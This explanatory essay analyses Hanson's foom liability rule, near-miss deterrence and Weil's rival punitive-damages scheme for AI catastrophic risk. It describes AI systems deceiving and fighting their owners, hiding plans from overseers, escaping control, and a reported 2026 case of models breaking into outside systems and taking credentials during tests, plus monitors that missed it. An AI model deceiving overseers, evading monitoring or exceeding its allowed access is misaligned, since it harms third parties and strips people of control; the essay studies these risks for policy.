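# Robin Hanson's foom liability proposal and the objection that extinction leaves no one to sue or pay

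## What is foom liability, and how would the damages be calculated?

Foom liability is a legal rule that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in April 2023 for harm done by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that show signs of escaping their owners' control. The owner of such a system would pay for the harm however careful the owner had been, would owe extra damages that grow steeply with the number of danger signs, and would have to carry insurance to cover these damages. "Foom" is slang for the disaster the rule aims to prevent, in which one AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Because nobody could sue after that, Hanson's rule applies to smaller accidents that resemble foom, in the hope that companies that try to prevent those will also prevent the large one.

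Hanson is an associate professor at George Mason University. His staff page, George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, also lists degrees in physics and philosophy and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He set out the whole proposal in a short blog post, *Foom Liability* (2023). A month earlier, an open letter had asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and people who disliked that idea were looking for other ways to address the risk. *A few questions for policymaking in the age of AI*, an essay from the same weeks on the blog Strange Loop Canon, called the pause impossible to enforce and took Hanson's suggestion as the start of a more practical conversation. The blogger Peter McCluskey's reply, also titled *Foom Liability* (June 2023), described the proposal as partly a response to the calls for a pause, but Hanson's post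 does not mention the letter and offers the rule only "as a compromise".

### A policy from someone who doubts the scenario

Foom, as Hanson describes it, depends on a long chain of assumptions. An AI system assigned to improve itself finds an unusually "lumpy" innovation, meaning a single discovery that brings a big jump where progress normally comes in small steps. The innovation stays secret, so rival projects cannot copy it and keep pace. It is huge, improves the system's ability across a very wide range of tasks, and keeps yielding rapid gains over many orders of magnitude. Along the way, the system becomes an agent with a wide scope of values and actions. Its values, which Hanson defines as whatever best explains its choices, change radically. Its owners notice nothing alarming, or fail to act on what they notice, until the system can hide its plans or wrest control from them and resist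 opposition. It keeps growing, then acts on its changed values and kills everyone.

Hanson thinks foom is unlikely. A month before the post, Hanson and Hanania (2023) discussed the reasons in a podcast episode, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*: the history of the world gives such an event a very low starting probability, and firms, which are already "superintelligences" of a kind, improve only slowly. In his essay *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argued that most fears about AI make sense in ordinary economic terms, as fears of losing familiar contests for economic and political power. The exception was foom, which was also the main fear of most people who answered a poll of his 77,000 Twitter followers.

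Hanson does not want policy on foom to depend on his own estimate of the risk, or on anyone else's. He prefers what he calls robust policies, which should raise total welfare over a wide range of possible facts. For foom, that means a rule that brings large benefits if the risk is high and imposes low costs if it is low. A liability rule seems promising because nobody pays until somebody suffers harm. If AI systems never deceive their owners or fight them for control, courts will hear few such cases.

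The claim that the rule would cost little is the weaker half of the argument, because companies must buy insurance before any accident happens and would pay for it even in a world where foom is impossible. McCluskey first thought foom liability came close to a total ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), but later considered it a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban. The rule's cost in a safe world depends heavily on two numbers that Hanson leaves open.

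### Three departures from ordinary liability

Foom liability would be part of tort law. In Filan (2024), *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor with his own liability proposal, describes a tort as roughly any civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which one private party can sue another. Common examples are car crashes, medical malpractice and defective products. A claimant who wins normally receives compensatory damages, a sum of money that in theory leaves the claimant indifferent between having both the injury and the money and having neither.

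Hanson first chooses strict liability over negligence. Under negligence, people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. The law treats car accidents this way, so a driver who was sober, attentive and within the speed limit may owe nothing to the person the car hit. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Hanson's examples are dynamite and pet tigers. If a tiger gets out and mauls a neighbor, its owner is liable even if the cage was well built. Hanson explains the difference by familiarity, since courts can judge careful driving much better than careful tiger-keeping. Nobody knows the proper level of care for a machine that rewrites itself, so it makes sense to use a rule that doesn't require courts to decide it.

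Lawyers draw the line somewhat differently. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* uses the same two examples, wild animals and dynamite, to argue for strict treatment of advanced AI, but on the ground that the consequences can be "abnormally dangerous". The difference matters because Hanson hoped to keep estimates of AI risk out of the policy. As Weil told Filan, a judge has to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. To decide that for AI, the judge has to take some view of how risky AI is. A statute that simply imposed strict liability for the harms on Hanson's list would avoid this problem in court, though legislators would still have to agree that the list was worth writing.

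The proposal is also somewhat vague about who pays. Hanson writes of an AI's "owners", and once of its "owners/builders". *A few questions for policymaking in the age of AI* describes the proposal as making developers such as OpenAI liable for any harm from AI development, but Hanson wants extra liability only for "certain AI-mediated harms". The essay also counters Hanson with the economist Tyler Cowen's point that the law does not generally make publishers pay when criminals and terrorists find dangerous information in books and maps. This is a good point about customers who misuse a tool, but it has less force against Hanson's rule, since most of the danger signs on his list concern what the AI system itself did, such as deceiving people or resisting its owners.

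The second step adds punitive damages, which are owed on top of compensation. Hanson would use them to offset harms that escape penalty, rather than for retribution. Suppose only one in ten harms leads to a penalty, because the others go undetected or nobody can prove what caused them. A company that owes only compensation then expects to pay for a tenth of the harm it does, so it will spend too little on prevention. If it owes ten times the harm whenever a court holds it liable, its expected payment equals the harm. As Weil explains, US courts can currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's due process clause limits their size relative to compensation. Hanson's rule requires neither malice nor recklessness, so US law would have to change to allow it.

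The third step is compulsory insurance. Because the harm may exceed the wealth of whoever is responsible, Hanson would make people at substantial risk of liability prove in advance that they could pay. The threat of damages deters people too little if they are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay what a court would award. A company with $50 million in assets loses the same $50 million whether the award is $100 million or $3 billion, so without insurance it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Whether any insurer could cover the sums in question is a separate, serious problem.

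### The formula

Hanson puts the extra liability into one line:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total amount of damages owed, and H is the harm that the victims suffered. M and F are parameters that lawmakers would have to choose. M is a fixed sum of money greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is a count, from the following list, of the conditions that contributed to causing the harm:

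- the system was self-improving
- it was agentic, meaning that it pursued goals through its own actions
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it engaged in intentional deception
- its owner was negligent in monitoring it
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property belonging to someone other than its owners

Every item on Hanson's list except theft comes from the foom story. He leaves out the story's secret, lumpy innovation and the enormous gains in ability that follow from it. Both would be hard to prove in court. They also distinguish foom from lesser accidents, so a rule meant to cover lesser accidents cannot require them.

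A reader of the post asked Hanson what event would trigger the rule. His reply, which a commenter quotes under the LessWrong copy of McCluskey's *Foom Liability*, was that A must have caused B a hurt that A had a duty to avoid, that an AI must have mediated the hurt, and that one of the eight factors must have been present. This settles a puzzle about the algebra. With no harm at all the formula still returns a positive number, because M is positive, and on paper everyone would owe money for having done nothing. The reply rules that out. Somebody must have suffered harm, and N is always at least 1. (The reply is looser than the post on one point. It asks only that a factor was present, where the post counts factors that contributed to the harm. For a company whose products are all agentic, a good deal hangs on which wording a court would follow.)

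If an accident does $10 million of harm and M is $1 million, the sum in the brackets is $11 million. The rest of the calculation depends on F and N.

| Conditions (N) | D if F = 2 | D as a multiple of the harm | D if F = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22 million | 2.2 | $12.1 million |
| 2 | $44 million | 4.4 | $13.3 million |
| 4 | $176 million | 17.6 | $16.1 million |
| 8 | $2.816 billion | 281.6 | $23.6 million |

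With F at 2, each further condition doubles the damages. For the same harm, the AI's owner would pay 128 times as much if an accident met all eight conditions as if it met only one. Hanson intends this, because he wants liability to be higher the closer an accident came to an actual foom. With F at 1.1, the eight-condition accident costs only about twice as much as the one-condition accident, and as F approaches 1, the formula approaches plain strict liability with a surcharge of M.

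M matters most when the harm is small. A system might deceive its operators and break free, but do only $10,000 of damage before someone shuts it down. If M were zero and F were 2, meeting all eight conditions would bring the bill to $2.56 million, which a large AI company would hardly notice. With M at $1 million, the bill is about $259 million. Hanson does not explain why he included M, but it seems likely that he wanted to make such escapes expensive, since one that did little damage may just have been lucky. M also applies to minor mishaps, however. A software agent that causes $10,000 of damage and meets one condition would cost its owner $2.02 million, about 200 times the loss. When the harm is $1 billion, M adds only a tenth of one percent to the bill.

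Hanson does not derive the formula from any estimate of how often harms escape punishment. Multiplying the harm by 17.6, as the formula does when four conditions are met, would be right if about one such harm in eighteen led to a penalty. Hanson does not say in the post why four conditions should correspond to one in eighteen, or why theft should get the same weight as self-improvement. Weil's rival scheme ties the extra damages to an estimate of the risk the company took. Hanson thinks people who agree on some cautious policy of this sort could then "just argue over" the values of M and F. That would narrow the dispute, but risk estimates would still matter, because someone who shares Hanson's doubts about foom will want F close to 1, and someone who expects foom will want it far higher. At F = 3, the eight-condition accident in the table would cost about $72 billion.

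The mild-sounding conditions would be the first to increase damages, because "agentic" and "wide scope of tasks" describe a great deal of ordinary software. *A few questions for policymaking in the age of AI* listed AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two early programs that set a language model to work on tasks by itself, among the products of spring 2023. If those two traits contributed to a mundane $10 million accident, the owner would owe $44 million at F = 2, even without any deception or struggle for control.

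The "negligent owner monitoring" condition raises a different problem, because it makes courts decide what counts as proper care, which strict liability was supposed to spare them. The claimant can win without that decision, but the size of the award depends on it. In the four-condition example, if negligent monitoring is one of the four, an owner who persuades the court that the monitoring was adequate reduces the award from $176 million to $88 million. Both sides would therefore have good reason to hire experts and contest the point. The condition is presumably there because it rewards owners for watching their systems closely.

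In June 2024 Hanson added a line about who should receive the money. It says that the victims should get "not much more than D" and that the rest should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". But D is already the whole amount owed, so nothing would be left over. The sentence makes sense if he meant H, the harm. In the eight-condition example, the victims would then receive roughly their $10 million, and about $2.8 billion would go somewhere else, perhaps to the government. Hanson gives no reason for this split. One possible reason is that people who stood to collect 280 times their losses might not try very hard to avoid an accident.

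An earlier addition, made soon after the post went up, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that foom is likely and deadly, who has long disagreed with Hanson about it. "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping," Yudkowsky wrote. This is a notable concession from him, but it depends on worldwide enforcement, which would be hard to achieve. McCluskey similarly argues that the rule would need an international agreement to address the risks that worry him most, and that some countries would tolerate fly-by-night insurers whose policies would not cover much of the liability in practice.

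## Can penalties for near misses deter a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue?

Even if every country enforced the rule, no one could collect damages for foom itself. This objection combines two problems. After human extinction, there would be no claimant and no court. After a lesser disaster, such as one that killed a million people, claimants and courts would survive, but no company could pay what it owed. Insurance might reduce that shortfall, but no amount of money would help after extinction, because no one could bring a lawsuit.

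A company's owners would die with everyone else in an extinction, but that may not deter them enough to make lawsuits unnecessary. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with Filan, Weil argued that destroying the world is orders of magnitude less bad for the people who do it than for the world. Suppose a company sees a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, the expected loss of life is $80 billion, against an expected gain of $50 billion. That is a bad bet for the world, but the company's owners might willingly take it.

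### The near-miss reply

Hanson's original *Foom Liability* already offered an answer to the objection that extinction leaves no one to sue. The foom story requires so many things to go wrong at once that, for every extreme case, there are probably many similar cases that stop short. An AI system might try but fail to hide its plans or to take control from its owners. Or it might succeed at both but have abilities too narrow to threaten humanity. People survive in all these cases, so somebody can sue. Heavy penalties would make owners work hard to avoid such near misses, and Hanson expects that work to make the worst case less likely too.

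Hanson says only that it "seems plausible" that near misses are more common than the catastrophe itself, and he infers this from how specific the foom story is. The inference is weaker than it looks, because most of the ways the story could fail would harm no one. If the AI never finds the unusually large innovation it needs, for example, there is no harm to sue over. The rule needs failures at the late steps, when the AI can already hurt people but people can still stop it. How common those are depends on how quickly an AI passes through that stage, which is much of what Hanson and believers in foom disagree about. The summary of AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, reports that he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. The near-miss reply fits that view better than it fits the view of the foom believers he was offering a compromise.

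Readers of McCluskey's essay on the forum LessWrong argued over whether the reply could work in law. One objected that liability is for harms, not risks. Nobody can sue over extinction, and the commenter had not seen anyone describe a specific lesser harm that would support a claim. Another reader quoted Hanson's near-miss passage and gave the example of a company that lets its AI send email without supervision, which makes email scams possible and, at the extreme, an AI-engineered pandemic. Scam victims can sue, so a company that fears being sued has a reason to start supervising the email.

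The critic replied that a near miss, by definition, damages nobody. The other reader then quoted Hanson's clarification that the rule applies only if somebody was hurt. That greatly weakened the critic's objection, because extra damages for a harm that courts already recognize are far less unusual than damages for a risk.

The clarification makes the rule workable as tort law, but it leaves out some of the most alarming cases. McCluskey's *Foom Liability* describes an AI that seriously attempts to conquer the world. It uses hacking and blackmail to gain apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, and it releases scandalous evidence about influential people who had warned against AI. Someone then shuts it down before it has clearly harmed any innocent people. McCluskey guesses that the right penalty would be about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, but under Hanson's clarification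 the owner would apparently owe nothing.

A tiny injury would change the result. With the example values from the previous section ($1 million for M and 2 for F), the owner would owe about $256 million if the attempt met all eight conditions and cost one bystander a single dollar. A good lawyer could probably find such a bystander, since blackmail and leaked scandals usually hurt somebody. But it is strange for so much to depend on such a small loss, and $256 million is still well below the low end of McCluskey's range.

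Lawmakers could drop the requirement of harm and fine the owner. The LessWrong critic pointed to tobacco and environmental law, where legislation deals with such risks through fines, outside the liability system. Fines would cover McCluskey's case, but they would remove much of the apparent cost advantage of Hanson's rule, because companies would pay even when nobody was hurt.

A reader of Hanson's post objected that people will tend to stop a potentially world-destroying event either before it hurts anyone or after it has killed so many people that the company is bankrupt. If so, few cases will have both a victim and a company that can still pay. Nobody has good evidence on how many such cases to expect.

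### How large would the penalty have to be?

The near-miss reply implies a size for the damages, though Hanson does not work it out. Suppose an AI system has a probability p of causing a near miss that does harm H, and a probability q of causing a catastrophe that does harm C, for which nobody can collect. The expected harm is then pH + qC. The company pays only after a near miss, so if the court awards D, its expected payment is pD. Setting the two equal and dividing by p gives

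D = H + (q/p) × C

The first term is ordinary compensation. The second charges the company, when the near miss happens, for the catastrophe it risked. Weil describes this as pulling liability forward.

Suppose p is 1%, H is $10 million, q is 0.01% and C is $100 billion. The catastrophe is a hundredth as likely as the near miss, so D is $10 million plus a hundredth of $100 billion, or $1.01 billion. If the court awarded only compensation, the company would expect to pay $100,000 for a system whose expected harm is $10.1 million. With the same example values as before, Hanson's formula gives $704 million for six conditions and $1.408 billion for seven. It is therefore about right for an accident that meets most of the conditions, but only with these probabilities. The next table changes p and keeps everything else the same.

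| Chance of a near miss (p) | Penalty needed (D) | Conditions needed at F = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $110 million | between 3 and 4 |
| 1% | $1.01 billion | between 6 and 7 |
| 0.1% | $10.01 billion | more than 8 |
| 0.01% | $100.01 billion | more than 8 |

The example formula reaches its maximum of $2.8 billion when all eight conditions are met. The rarer near misses are, the larger the penalty for each must be to deter a catastrophe, and no penalty is large enough if there are no near misses.

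Extinction would also do far more than $100 billion of harm, since eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion. Even if the chance of extinction were one in a million, and the chance of a near miss still 1%, D would be about $8 trillion. Lawmakers could raise the formula's result to that figure when eight conditions are met by setting F to about 5.4. A mundane $10 million accident involving an agentic system with a wide scope of tasks would then cost about $320 million. No company could pay $8 trillion, so a penalty large enough to answer the objection that no one would be left to sue would still face the objection that no one could pay.

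### Would the warnings come first?

Another reader of Hanson's post argued that people fear foom because they don't expect near misses. An AI clever enough to take over would see that waiting would improve its chances. If its abilities were growing fast, an even chance of success would soon become a near certainty.

Weil suggested on AXRP that some AI systems would act early, because further training might change their goals if they waited. Such a system might act despite poor odds and fail. Weil imagines one that scams people online to build up resources, and perhaps takes over the server it runs on, before somebody shuts it down. The people it scammed could then sue.

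Weil also argues that the rule can work without any lawsuits. If a statute is in force and companies expect to pay for near misses, they may take enough care that no near miss happens. For this to work, they must think that, for any particular system, a near miss is likely to come before a catastrophe. The scheme then depends less on whether near misses happen and more on what executives believe. In a comment under Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil accepts that the scheme "wouldn't work very well" if the key decision-makers expect warning shots to be rare. It can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. Weil adds that it is not clear any politically viable policy would do much about the rest.

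Courts that develop rules case by case can't credibly announce their policy in advance, and if AI systems become overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, the first lawsuits won't finish in time to influence anyone. Weil therefore wants legislatures to act early, and Hanson's rule would need a statute anyway.

When a critic complained that Hanson's liability rule would slow progress, he replied that if near misses are rare, lawsuits will be rare too, and the effect on the industry will be modest. That is a fair answer to the complaint. But lawsuits would be just as rare if foom were coming without any warning, and a modest effect on the industry would then do little to deter it.

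The best case for near-miss penalties is probably McCluskey's, because it doesn't need companies to believe that AI could cause extinction. McCluskey worries more about an overconfident laboratory whose insurer sees a 5% chance of a minor war where McCluskey sees a 5% chance of extinction, and is not very worried that a laboratory will train a system it thinks has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The prospect of paying for the war could restrain the overconfident laboratory. Even so, McCluskey guesses that liability would provide only about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because accidents can do more damage than any company can pay for.

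### Would the same precautions prevent the catastrophe?

Suppose a precaution in the $1.01 billion example halves the chances of both a near miss and a catastrophe. It reduces the company's expected damages and the expected harm by $5.05 million each, so the company has exactly the right incentive to take it.

Now suppose that a different fix eliminates the near misses but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. It would save the company the whole $10.1 million, although it would reduce the expected harm by only $100,000. The company would therefore have reason to spend millions on a fix that also removes its only warning. A precaution that halved the chance of catastrophe but did nothing about near misses would reduce the expected harm by $5 million. Under a fixed formula like Hanson's, however, it would save the company nothing unless it also removed one of the listed conditions.

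Weil also concedes that companies might "iron out" the failures that people can sue over without solving the catastrophic risk. Weil calls this a Goodhart problem, after the rule that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it. To address it, Weil would award extra damages only to the extent that precautions against the actual harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Some kinds of catastrophe may have no related near misses, and Weil accepts that these would need other policies.

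Hanson's list of conditions is a rougher attempt to solve the same problem. A company can reduce its liability by monitoring its systems more closely or by making them less likely to deceive people, and both would probably help against foom. But training could instead produce an AI that deceives more skillfully. That would also lower the number of cases that reach court, and it is hard to tell the two outcomes apart from outside.

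### Would anyone find out?

If only one near miss in ten leads to a successful claim, the penalty in the running example rises to $10.1 billion. Larger penalties also give companies more reason to hide near misses. One reader suggested to Hanson that a company that caught its AI trying to escape would tell nobody. Someone, probably Hanson, replied that companies will want to prevent the near misses nobody detects in order to prevent the ones that somebody does. This makes sense before a near miss, when a company can't know whether it will become public, but it doesn't discourage a company from hiding one that nobody else knows about. Another reader hoped that an employee would bet against the company's shares and leak the story.

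Liability may also discourage companies from looking for problems, as Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company that tests its product and records the risks also produces evidence for the people who later sue it. The records can show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which opens the way to punitive damages. The same thing happens in lawsuits over toxic substances, but regulators can demand tests and disclosure from makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI development. The gap matters more for AI because society relies on the companies themselves to discover the risks.

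Strict liability would only partly fix this and might make it worse. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to let anyone download its model or to keep it on its own servers, where logs record who used it. If a criminal uses the downloaded version in an attack, the victims may be unable to prove which model was involved, so the riskier kind of release protects the company from claims. Under negligence, the company must also worry that a jury will find the release careless, a worry that strict liability removes.

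Hanson's rule gives owners some reason to keep good records, because negligent monitoring is one of the eight conditions. But poor records can still reduce what an owner owes if they leave several other conditions unproven. Suppose that in the $10 million accident, good records would prove five conditions: the system was agentic, had a wide scope, deceived people, changed its values and fought its owners. At F = 2, the owner would owe $352 million. With poor records, the victims might prove only that the system was agentic, that it had a wide scope and that the monitoring was negligent. The owner would then owe $88 million.

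Lawmakers could give negligent monitoring more weight. Ramakrishnan similarly suggests extra damages for companies that fail to discover or disclose the harm they caused, or that fail to hire independent investigators. But Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require companies to investigate the risks before any harm occurs.

Incidents from 2026 show how much the detection of near misses can depend on a company's willingness to search its own records. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic had searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The first two organizations it reached had not noticed anything.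 The search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for an outside reviewer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, adds that one type of monitor would have missed the most worrying incident even if it had been running, because the model's stated reasoning would have led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

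In that incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and it then got into a security company's database. Anthropic's July report puts no dollar figure on the harm. Two of Hanson's conditions seem clearly met, since the model was agentic and had a wide scope of tasks. Three are arguable:

- **Theft:** the model took and used another company's credentials, which a court might or might not treat as property.
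- **Negligent monitoring:** Anthropic accepts that watching the tests in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.
- **Deception:** the software was a trap for whoever installed it, but Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal its actions.

The other three conditions look absent. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, and it describes nothing like self-improvement. N is therefore from 2 to 5, though the two sides could dispute the exact value. If the victims' losses came to $1 million (an invented figure), Anthropic would owe between $8 million and $64 million at F = 2.

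The three absent conditions are the ones most characteristic of foom. The system was recklessly pursuing the task it had been given, so the extra damages would mostly be for traits it shares with many useful products. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it would risk harm to finish its task. Both faults could plausibly contribute to a much larger disaster, but neither would raise the damages because neither is on Hanson's list.

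## How does Gabriel Weil's proposal differ from Hanson's?

Weil wants the extra damages to match a jury's best estimate of the catastrophic harm that a company risked, whereas Hanson's depend on the number of danger signs. Weil's proposal first appeared in his draft law review article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The article cites Hanson's blog post, the only similar earlier proposal Filan knew of when he interviewed Weil for AXRP. Ramakrishnan cites the article under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027.

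Weil and Hanson both want strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages. Weil bases strict liability on an existing legal category, abnormally dangerous activities, which covers uncommon activities that remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil would have courts add the training and deployment of AI systems whose behavior is hard to predict or control. This specifies who pays in more detail than Hanson's "owners" does. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, each would be strictly liable if its own step was abnormally dangerous, and otherwise liable only for negligence.

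Weil would also require more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the amount depends on the capabilities a company expects before training and on those found in tests before deployment. A company that could not find an affordable policy could not go ahead.

### A charge for harm that nobody could collect

The argument for raising damages because some harms escape penalty predates both proposals. Weil cites Polinsky and Shavell, who made it, and applies it to harms that escape liability because they are too large for anyone to collect damages.

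Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff would receive:

S = U × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

Weil writes N where this formula has U, but N already stands for Hanson's count of conditions. The terms are:

- **S:** the punitive damages owed to this plaintiff
- **U:** the expected harm from the company's conduct that nobody could collect for
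- **CP:** the plaintiff's compensatory damages
- **CT:** the total expected harm from the company's conduct that people could collect for
- **EP:** the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury
- **EA:** the average elasticity across all the harms that people could collect for

Elasticity here is the percentage by which a precaution reduces the uninsurable risk, divided by the percentage by which it reduces the plaintiff's expected harm. If a precaution halves both, the elasticity is 1. If it halves the plaintiff's expected harm but cuts the uninsurable risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

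Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, for which U is the $80 billion calculated earlier. A plaintiff who suffered 1% of the expected compensable harm, in a way that had half the average elasticity, would receive $80 billion × 0.01 × 0.5, or $400 million.

The elasticity terms direct more of the money to the injuries that reveal most about the danger. Suppose an AI system does $6 million of harm by deceiving people and $4 million through ordinary bugs. Precautions that reduce the harm from deception reduce the uninsurable risk by the same proportion (an elasticity of 1), while fixing the bugs doesn't reduce it at all (an elasticity of 0). The average elasticity, weighted by harm, is 0.6. The people the system deceived would share all of U, and those harmed by the bugs would get only compensation.

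However, these terms only divide U among the plaintiffs. If every harm had the same weak connection to a catastrophe, EP/EA would be 1 for every plaintiff and the company would still owe all of U. This is hard to reconcile with Weil's answer to the Goodhart problem, which would reduce the extra damages in such cases.

### Expected harm or harm done?

Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. Some participants fall ill and sue. Weil thinks the company was lucky, since a system with larger ambitions might have hidden its faults until it could do far more damage.

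Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives an example in which 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so U, the expected cost, is $2 billion. Each participant suffered 1% of the harm and so receives 1% of U, or $20 million, on top of compensation.

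That calculation divides by the harm the system actually did, although Weil's formula defines CT as expected harm. Weil switches from expected to actual harm when explaining how to estimate CT. He reasons that a company will probably withdraw a system once it has misbehaved, so the jury need only add up the harm already done. The two amounts are the same if the near miss was certain to happen, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

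Suppose the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of going wrong. The expected compensable harm was then $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is 10% of that, so each would receive 10% of U, or $200 million, and the company would owe $20 billion in punitive damages instead of $2 billion. The larger figure is right for deterrence because a one-in-ten chance of paying $20 billion costs the company $2 billion on average, which equals U, the uninsurable harm it risked. With the smaller award, the company would expect to pay only $200 million, a tenth of U.

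The expected-harm reading also gives companies less incentive to fix the near misses without fixing the underlying danger. If the company halves the chance of a scandal in the trial but leaves the catastrophe just as likely, the award doubles to $40 billion and the expected payment stays at $2 billion. If the jury counts only harm done, the same fix saves the company $100 million. Weil claims that such fixes would not reduce expected punitive damages unless they eliminated compensable harm altogether, but this is true only if CT means expected harm.

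Counting only harm done creates a stranger problem. If the first and only person a system hurts is the victim of a billing error, that person's injury is 100% of the harm, and its elasticity is also the average. Unless that elasticity were exactly zero, the victim would receive all of U under the formula. Weil would reserve punitive damages for harms that are correlated with uninsurable risk, so a judge would presumably deny the award, but the formula has no such limit. If CT is read as expected harm instead, the jury has to estimate how likely the near miss was, which is also unknown.

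### A count against an estimate

On AXRP, Weil made three criticisms of Hanson's formula. He said that raising a multiplier to the power of the number of conditions seemed "fairly arbitrary". Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so it is unclear how a court should treat a system that is only partly self-improving. And he saw no good reason to weight the conditions equally. Weil recalled discussing the formula with Hanson, and said Hanson's motive was to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubted that it would limit discretion by much, because courts would have to argue over each condition.

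The clinical trial shows how differently the schemes work. The system was agentic, deceived people, and probably had a wide scope of tasks, so Hanson's N would be 3. With the earlier example values ($1 million for M and 2 for F), the company would owe $88 million. The table compares this with Weil's total, which includes compensation and uses his own method of dividing by the harm done.

| Chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Total under Weil's formula | Total under Hanson's formula |
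|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2.01 billion | $88 million |
| 0.01% | $110 million | $88 million |
| 0.0001% | $11 million | $88 million |

Hanson's figure doesn't change because the accident is the same in every row. This supports Weil's complaint that Hanson's formula is only loosely related to the risk. If a company could show that its system had no goals beyond the trial, and so was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it would pay much less under Weil's scheme but the same under Hanson's.

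But awards under Hanson's rule are much easier to predict. Lawmakers would set M and F in advance, and the jury would only have to assess the harm and count the conditions. A dispute over one condition changes the award by a factor of two, and even the difference between one condition and eight is a factor of 128. Under Weil's proposal, each side would bring its own experts on the chance that a particular system would cause a catastrophe, and the jury would choose a figure within the range of reasonable estimates. Two experts could easily disagree by a factor of 2,000, which is the difference between the top and bottom rows. A judge could overturn the jury's figure only if no reasonable jury could have reached it.

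Weil suggests ways to make the estimate less of a guess. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it, and another would estimate the chance that it would do it if it could. Multiplying the two chances by the harm, then adding the results for every way anyone has thought of, gives a minimum value for U. The jury should base its estimate on what the company knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system, and should not raise it merely because an accident followed.

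Weil also lists more general signs of uninsurable risk, including deception, resistance to shutdown, breadth of capabilities and capacity for self-modification. These closely match four of Hanson's conditions. The two schemes would therefore use much of the same evidence, but Weil would have experts weigh it, while Hanson would have the jury count how many conditions were met.

The two mildest conditions on Hanson's list, "agentic" and "wide scope of tasks", distinguish even fewer AI products in 2026 than they did in 2023. Ramakrishnan notes that general-purpose models already work as programmers, research assistants and customer-service representatives. If those traits contribute to most of their accidents, N will usually start at 2. At F = 2, the two conditions would quadruple almost every award without doing much to help a court identify which accidents came close to foom. They would still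 make general-purpose agents more expensive than narrow tools, and Hanson might want that, since a narrow tool can't take over the world. If lawmakers deleted them, the clinical trial would meet one condition and the company would owe $22 million. Weil's formula avoids this problem because a trait increases damages only if it increases U.

Filan suggested spending a year working out a compromise, a simple formula something like Hanson's that approximates the results of Weil's and leaves juries little discretion. It could, for example, give each condition its own multiplier, perhaps 1.1 for being agentic and 10 for fighting the owners, with smaller multipliers for partial cases. Weil thought a good formula like this would be very valuable, but that nobody yet had the technical knowledge to write one. Experts could present it in court, but judges would be unlikely to impose it on juries without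 legislation. A legislature could require juries to follow it by statute.

### Would companies get the message?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that Weil's punitive damages would make companies much more careful. Harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and courts' estimates of the correlation would probably be ad hoc and vary widely from case to case. Companies would get a "very oblique and noisy signal", and might decide that a powerful legal team was a less risky investment than safety. Trout would rather charge developers a fee, based on a survey of experts, before each training run.

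Weil replied to the complaint about noise that juries need not be accurate, so long as they are not biased in one direction, because a company deciding whether to take a risk cares about the average award. This works for a company that can pay any award. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, but half of juries would award $400 million and half would award $3.6 billion. The average is still correct, but a company with $1 billion would expect to lose only $700 million, because it can't pay most of the larger award.

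Noise also makes insurance harder to price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists limiting or banning punitive damages as ways to make AI liability more insurable, and notes that Weil wants to expand such damages. His insurance requirement therefore conflicts somewhat with his proposal for punitive damages.

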